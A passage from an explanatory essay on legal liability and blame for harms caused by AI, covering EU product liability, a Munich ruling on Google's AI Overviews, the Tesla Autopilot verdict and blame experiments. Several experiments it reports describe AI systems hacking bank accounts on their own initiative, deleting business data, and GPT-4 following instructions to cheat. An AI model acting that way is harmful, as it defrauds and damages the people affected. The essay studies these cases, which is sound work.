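Suppose one person in 100,000 has the rare combination of genes that made the man's dose dangerous. The developer's 50,000 test records had only a 39% chance of including at least one such patient, and the developer would have needed about 300,000 records for a 95% chance. A judge in a negligence case might well think it unreasonable to demand so many. The defence does not mention cost, so if 300,000 suitable records existed and analysing them would have revealed the pattern, the developer should lose. If geneticists had not yet identified the genes involved, it would probably win.

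The man might lose before the court considers the defence, because the public may not be entitled to expect a system to be safe for people with a combination of genes that nobody has studied. In that case the system is not defective.

Whether the defence is justified depends on the purpose of strict liability. If the purpose is to encourage precautions, making developers pay for undiscoverable defects achieves little, except perhaps to prompt more research. If it is to compensate victims, the defence is hard to justify, because the man is harmed just as much whether or not the defect could have been discovered. The directive lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of products if this is proportionate and in the public interest. They may also set up funds for people who cannot recover compensation from anyone liable for a defective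 product. Some states already have schemes for people harmed by medicines that were not defective, and a similar scheme for medical AI would give the man his best chance of compensation.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that do depend on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

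As a result, the new presumptions will help a patient who sues the developer over a defect, but not one who sues the hospital for carelessly using a system that has no defect. The claim against the hospital still depends on each country's own law. This difference is odd, since the hospital may hold much of the evidence about how its staff used the system.

### Google's AI summaries

Courts can also order someone to stop causing harm without finding fault. In LG München I (2026), a ruling of 28 May, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that accompany search results. The case began when someone searched for the name of a publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and dubious business practices. It had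 confused two related Munich publishers with other companies. The first source it linked to, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

The court applied sections 1004 and 823(1) of the German Civil Code to protect the companies' reputation. Under these sections, a court can order whoever causes an unlawful interference to stop, even if that party was not at fault. The court issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. Damages under section 823 require intent or negligence, so the ruling does not establish that Google must pay for every false summary.

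Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but gave several reasons why this was no defence:

- The overview made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- People are normally liable for a false statement even if others could discover that it is false. A newspaper, for example, is liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate.
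- An overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link.

The last reason also applies to a developer that sells a dosing system to save doctors time and then blames them for not redoing the calculation. A further problem with Google's defence was that users could have checked, but the publishers suffered the harm and had no influence over whether anyone checked.

The court also wanted to avoid leaving the publishers without protection. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms.

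Knowledge still had some relevance. The court considered the possibility that Google had to check a summary only after a complaint. But the publishers had complained in February, by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty to check may matter more in practice than the finding that the summaries are Google's own statements.

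Other courts may disagree. Grünecker reports that four days later a Berlin court declined to attribute AI search summaries to the provider, because users understand them as summaries of other websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other. According to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google announced in June that it planned to appeal the Munich ruling. The Decoder (2026) reported a statement in which Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify".

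### Treating an AI agent like an employee

The security expert Bruce Schneier defends a broader rule in his essay *AI and Liability* (2026). A company is liable for mistakes by writers it employs and bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

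Ordinary vicarious liability does not cover AI agents, because they cannot commit a legal wrong. A court could instead ask whether the agent's conduct would have been negligent in a human employee. Under that test, the hospital would have to pay if its agent used three-month-old kidney results without saying so. The hospital would owe nothing to the man with the rare genes, because a careful human would have chosen the same dose.

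This test works less well for tasks that AI systems do better than people. Suppose a system detects tumours no radiologist could see, but misses one that similar systems would have found. A human would have missed it too, so the patient would get no compensation. As such systems become normal, it would be fairer to compare them with one another.

Who uses the agent also matters. A hospital chooses the agent's tasks, benefits from its work and can buy insurance. A person whose AI assistant books her holidays is more like a plumber's customer, who is not usually liable for the plumber's carelessness. Schneier mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for unwanted purchases. When the user is a consumer, it seems better to make the provider pay.

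The same rule could apply to public bodies as well as companies. Farrar describes a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024, which wrongly told business owners they could legally take a share of their workers' tips. Under the scheme modelled on medieval dog law, the city would have to correct such errors and compensate anyone they harmed, even though nobody at City Hall wrote the chatbot's answer.

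### Cost and innovation

Proposals for strict liability differ over who should pay. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and requiring them to have insurance. Schneier's rule would also place the cost on deployers, while Joshua Krook's 2026 proposal would place it on users. The revised Product Liability Directive places it mainly on manufacturers and does not allow national law to cap their liability.

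Critics object that such rules make useful products too expensive. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable, and that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews. Based on tests that found mistakes about 10% of the time, he calculates that Google produces 16,000 false summaries a second. This assumes that every Google search produces an overview, so the true number must be lower. Schneier would welcome pressure on Google to make harmful errors very rare. In one such error, a summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender.

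A more serious objection is that strict liability charges developers for the harm their products cause but does not reward them for the harm they prevent. Suppose that the dosing system reduces the number of dangerous doses from 50 a year to 20, and so the number of lasting injuries from five to two:

| Method | Cost of lasting injuries | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | £250,000 | Mostly the patients, unless a doctor was negligent |
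| Dosing system | £100,000 | The developer, which raises its price |

The system saves £150,000 a year in injury costs, but a hospital that looks only at its own budget might reject it because of the higher price. Making hospitals pay for serious dosing errors under either method could avoid this. So the objection is a good reason not to single out AI for strict liability where people do the same job less safely, but a weaker reason to leave the two injured patients without compensation.

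The directive makes some concessions to innovation. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Larger manufacturers can agree not to pass liability on to small software companies, though the injured person can still sue either company. The drafters also expected clear rules to encourage the use of AI by giving businesses more certainty.

### How a jury divided responsibility in Benavides v. Tesla

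Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a case in which both a driver and a manufacturer contributed to a death. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo.

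The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on roads it could not handle and because it did too little to keep them attentive. It switched off if a driver ignored its warnings, but the driver could turn it back on by putting the car in park and then back into drive. It had switched off 23 times in McGee's car over three months, including once on the trip that ended in the crash.

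In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. From the awards that the law firm Hanson Bridgett lists, Tesla's bill works out as follows:

- compensation for Benavides's parents and Angulo: $59 million + $70 million = $129 million
- Tesla's share: 33% × $129 million = about $43 million
- punitive damages against Tesla: $200 million
- total: about $243 million

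McGee had already settled with the Benavides family for an undisclosed sum. Under the EU's directive, Tesla, as the manufacturer of a defective car, would have owed the victims full compensation despite McGee's carelessness. It could then have tried to recover part of the money from him under national law. This rule protects victims if the driver has no money, whereas the Florida verdict made Tesla pay only its own share.

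The punitive damages are not based on strict liability, because they punish bad conduct. Before the trial, the judge allowed the jury to consider them, citing Elon Musk's statement that soon "having a human intervene will decrease safety". Musk said this although the system needed drivers to supervise it.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. The Chamber's brief opposes holding carmakers liable for omitting features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

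Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million if the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensation, but it would have no effect if the court multiplies the full compensation, because three times that is $387 million. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026) reports the states' argument that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. This is a better argument against the punitive damages than against Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, which only covers part of what the victims lost.

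### Paying without being to blame

A person can owe money for a harm even if she acted as she should have. In the American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently, since the ship could not safely have left. The shipowner still had to pay $500, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

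A hospital that introduces the dosing system is in a similar position, because it does the right thing and some patients are still harmed. The comparison is imperfect because most patients, unlike the dock owner, also benefit. Before anyone knew whose dose would be wrong, the system lowered the risk for nearly all of them. But the injured patients bear the whole loss while everyone else keeps the benefit, and it would cost the others little to share that loss.

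People can also be to blame without paying. If a doctor approves an overdose out of laziness, her employer, an insurer or the developer will probably compensate the patient, but that doesn't make her any less to blame. McGee would deserve just as much criticism for taking his eyes off the road if the jury had made Tesla pay all the damages.

Victims benefit when a developer can pay compensation without admitting fault, because the developer then has less reason to fight the claim for years or hide what went wrong. But if the developer is strictly morally answerable, it also owes the patient an account of how the overdose happened, and it should not make him sign away his right to that account to get his money.

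## How people assign blame in experiments

The jury in the Benavides case had to divide responsibility for a death between the driver and Tesla, and nobody can check whether its division was correct. But experiments can show what influences such judgements. Researchers give similar groups of people versions of an invented story that differ in one detail, then compare how much blame each group assigns. The results help predict how jurors, colleagues or the public will treat someone who used AI. They cannot establish whether that person is responsible, because people may react to details that should make no difference.

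Much of the evidence concerns medicine, where real cases are only starting to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article on claims against England's National Health Service. The body that handles these claims had just received its first negligence claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

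In 2019 the legal scholar Nicholson Price and his colleagues warned that malpractice law might deter doctors from following unusual AI advice. The law tends to favour standard care, so a doctor who gave a non-standard treatment on a system's advice would be taking a legal risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on American adults in 2020. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups.

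The story resembles the chemotherapy case. A doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system, which recommends either the standard dose or a non-standard one. In the 2020 version, the non-standard dose was five times as large. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one version and imagined judging the malpractice claim, laypeople as jurors and physicians as medical experts. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision, so a high rating favours the doctor. The average ratings in the later experiment were:

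| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepts | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejects | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was non-standard, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues call this pattern "follow both". People give a doctor credit both for following the AI and for providing standard care, and the two roughly balance when the AI recommends non-standard care.

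Price was partly right about American jurors. Doctors who followed non-standard advice scored lower than those who followed standard advice. But they would not have scored higher by rejecting the advice and giving the usual dose, so fear of a jury gives a doctor little reason to ignore an unusual recommendation.

The German physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to lay jurors. It is doubtful that "follow both" fits the physicians too, although Tacconelli and colleagues think it does. The pattern requires an interaction, meaning that the effect of accepting advice depends on the kind of advice, and the physicians' interaction was not significant (P = 0.23). A simpler rule, that following the AI is reasonable whatever it recommends, fits their ratings about as well. The advantage of accepting non-standard advice could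 plausibly have been as large as 0.67 points, nearly the same as the 0.72 points for accepting standard advice. A sample of 248 is too small to tell the two rules apart.

Among Americans, the difference between the average for accepting standard advice and the average for rejecting it also shrank, from 1.90 points in 2020 (5.77 versus 3.87) to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may have differed. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their American participants, mostly for not finishing or for failing attention checks, whereas real juries include inattentive people. AI systems have also improved greatly since 2023, so the penalty for rejecting their advice could now be larger or smaller.

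Another difficulty is that participants can tell from the harm whether the advice was correct. Tobia and colleagues point out that the advice was right in the cases where the doctor rejected it and wrong in the cases where the doctor accepted it. The low ratings for rejection may therefore be partly due to hindsight. A doctor who rejects bad advice usually harms nobody, and so never appears in court.

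Jurors would probably sympathise with the doctor in the chemotherapy case for accepting the recommended dose. But participants in these experiments didn't learn whether the doctor had checked the dose, so their ratings provide little evidence of how they would judge a doctor who approved it carelessly.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Participants do react to evidence about how reliable the AI is. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, who read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who sided with the patient:

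| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

It makes sense to judge a radiologist more harshly if she ignored a correct warning, because she had more reason to look again, and more leniently if half of such warnings are false. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" unless they are told about its errors.

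The error rates can mislead people too. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI catches 10 of them and raises 10 false alarms. It clears the other 980 scans and is wrong about 10 of those, or roughly 1%. A system that misses half of all bleeds could therefore have both error rates in the table. A juror who hears "1%" may conclude that even an excellent system missed this bleed and that no radiologist could have been expected to see it.

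The same research group later varied how the radiologist worked. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI correctly flags a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concludes that there is no bleeding. One group read that she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, while the other read that she had looked both before and after seeing it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 75% of the first group (106 of 142) and 53% of the second (74 of 140) found against her.

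Participants seem to have treated the extra reading as a sign of care, which is roughly what courts assess in negligence cases. But a radiologist often cannot choose how many times she reads each scan. If the hospital allows time for only one reading, she may lose a lawsuit because of the hospital's decision. The researchers asked participants only about the radiologist, so they could not blame the hospital.

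### Users, developers and the AI itself

People judge the user of an AI agent differently depending on who chose the harmful method. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the result.

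The 50 people in the first study gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI higher for causation (80 against 42) and foreseeability (68 against 38). Carro and Lagnado then changed who chose the method, and in another study swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions. The average blame was:

| What happened | Blame for whoever gave the instruction | Blame for whoever hacked the accounts |
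|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hack, person carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

People blamed an AI that followed an order to hack much less than a person who did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having little freedom to refuse. This fits the control condition for responsibility, although many current systems do refuse such requests.

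Giving the AI more independence did not always increase its share of the blame. In a further version, the AI had its own goal of gaining influence over society and decided by itself to raise money by hacking. Participants blamed it no more than an AI that had chosen only the method, and they blamed the user just as much as before. They seem to have assigned blame based on who decided to hack, regardless of whose goal the money served.

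Another study added a developer who had either released the system after tests showed it could attack banks, or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and judged both kinds of conduct about equally. This is surprising, because knowingly releasing a dangerous system seems worse than failing to find out that it is dangerous. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

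In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. People rated the blame of the user who had only asked for money at 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Her foreseeability rating fell from 42 to 18, although nothing suggested that she knew any less. These ratings came from different groups of people who read slightly different stories, so the comparison needs repeating. If the result holds up, a defendant could reduce her share of the blame by describing the software to the jury as separate components.

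### Where the AI's share goes

Courts cannot assign fault to an AI system, so jurors who blame one have to assign that fault to another party. In Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acted as jurors and judged stories such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI agent that deleted business data. They learned basic negligence law, then divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both of their stories, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. This tendency was largely unrelated to how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel.

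The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked for a new division. Three participants who had started with the same answer show how differently people dealt with this. Each had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI:

- One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, which now had 55%.
- Another spread it in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%.
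- The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and lowered the deployer to 30%.

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced his compensation by his share of the fault, the third juror's change would cost him $15,000. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Some of this was only proportional scaling, but in 27% of the answers that could be scaled, the victim or user received more fault than scaling would have given them. A few American states bar compensation if the victim is at all at fault, so a small shift can leave him with no compensation. Participants rarely moved fault across such a legal threshold after learning about it, even though an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay.

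California bans the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but a juror may still blame the AI and then assign part of that blame to the victim. A judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors to treat the AI's actions as the deployer's own, as courts often treat an employee's actions as the employer's.

### Whether oversight arrangements change blame

*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments, with 780 participants in all, about a hospital's AI triage system that wrongly gives low priority to a patient, who then dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

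In the first experiment (260 people), the nurse had to authorise every decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The ratings were much the same in the first two conditions. Removing her control changed her rating a great deal, as one would expect if people excuse someone who had no chance to intervene. It also changed the ratings for the IT staff and the board, but not for the AI.

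Regulators and scholars consider the difference between authorising each decision and stepping in when needed very important. The participants apparently did not, and that may be reasonable, since a nurse who approves hundreds of decisions without time to read them has little more real control than one who watches for problems. But the participants may also not have considered how hard it is for a nurse to notice one bad decision among hundreds that go ahead without her approval.

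The second experiment (520 people) also varied whether the system met the two conditions of meaningful human control, tracking relevant human reasons and being traceable to someone who understands it. Failing these conditions affected how people rated the IT staff and the board but made no significant difference to how they rated the nurse. Rating the nurse the same could be fair, because someone else may be the person who understands the system. A more worrying possibility is that people blame the nearest person equally however badly others designed her job, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The drone study by Faas and colleagues cannot settle this, because it had no outside observers judging the operators.

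Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *Where Responsibility Lies in Human-AI decision making*, analysed answers from 588 people about who is responsible when assistance from an AI system or robot fails. Prior knowledge of AI increased the responsibility that participants assigned to the system and to its developer or provider. Participants also assigned more to the developer or provider when the topic was very important to them. People who know more about AI may have a better idea of what its makers could have prevented. If so, blame may shift towards developers as the public becomes more familiar with AI, though the experiment did not track views over time.

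### Whether people cheat more through an AI

People may also behave differently if they expect an AI to take some of the blame. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money the higher the number they reported. Some reported it themselves, while others had a machine report it for them:

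| How the person reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting it themselves | 95% |
| Writing exact rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Choosing an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data set to train it | About half |
| Setting a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The last figure needs care because participants chose the goal on a seven-point scale. If only the "maximize accuracy" end counts as honest, people choosing at random would be honest one time in seven, or 14%. But random choice would also put only 14% at the "maximize profit" end, and at least a quarter of participants cheated as much as they could. Many therefore did so on purpose, and the vague setting probably made cheating easier.

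The machines also followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. When an instruction plainly asked for maximum cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time in the die-roll task, compared with 42% for human agents. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Newer models may refuse more often, but an assistant that never refuses removes one of the ordinary checks on a dishonest employer. There was weaker evidence that people wrote more dishonest instructions for a language model than for a human agent.

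Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people played a game in which a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, and delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation. Delegating requires people to commit in advance, which may help when everyone gains from keeping to a plan. In the die-roll task, by contrast, nobody in the group gained from honesty. In the theoretical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), AI agents can change how a population behaves even if each person's moral preferences stay the same, because the agents change which actions benefit people.

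The die-roll studies and Carro and Lagnado's results together point to an unfortunate incentive to give machines goals rather than explicit instructions. People cheated most when they gave the machine only a goal, and observers blamed a user much less for setting a goal than for ordering the crime. However, the user in the bank story had an innocent goal, whereas someone who chooses "maximize profit" in a die-roll task knows that the machine can earn more only by lying. That person foresees the dishonesty and wants the money from it, so leaving the method to the machine is no excuse. An experiment could test whether observers agree by asking how much they blame the people who chose each setting.

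### Which conditions people respond to

People's judgements often follow the conditions that philosophers set for blame. Participants took account of what a radiologist could know about the AI's reliability, and they judged a user who ordered a crime more harshly than one who did not expect it. Nguyen and Xu's team also tested a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues that blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and whether they could have. Participants answered yes or no to these two questions for each party. Where two parties had unintentionally caused the harm, the one with more "yes" answers got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But parties with identical answers often got quite different shares, so the two questions help to rank people by blame but not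 to work out how much each deserves.

The role of foreseeability is more doubtful. Philosophers ask what someone could have foreseen to decide whether to blame her, but participants may decide whether to blame her first and then judge what she could have foreseen. They thought the user who had only asked for money foresaw less, and was less to blame, when the software had two parts. A court that relies on jurors to decide what was foreseeable should therefore ask them about specific warnings and precautions, because those answers are harder to adjust to fit a verdict they have already reached.

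Participants also divided blame between parties when they didn't have to. Carro and Lagnado asked them to rate each party separately, so they could blame the developer without blaming the user less. Yet they gave the user a lower rating when the developer was included. Kiener and Zimmerman would call this a mistake, since a second culprit does not make the first less guilty. The lower rating might be reasonable if the developer's negligence made the user seem less able to anticipate the danger, but the user had left the system unsupervised whether or not the developer had tested it.

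None of these experiments varied whose values the decision expressed. A simple experiment could do this with two versions of a case in which the chemotherapy dose and the nerve damage are the same. In the first, the doctor decides to accept more nerve damage for better tumour control. In the second, the developer has built that trade-off into the AI without telling her. If Zeiser is right, people should see the decision as more her own in the first version, even if they blame her equally in the second for not asking about the trade-off.

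*In the loop, out of sync* argues that rules about responsibility need to fit ordinary people's intuitions, because people may otherwise see the rules as arbitrary and be less willing to follow them. This is a good reason to explain the rules clearly and find out where people are likely to resist them, but not to copy every intuition into law. For example, if jurors shift the AI's fault to the victim once they learn that the AI cannot pay, the victim needs a rule that prevents this.
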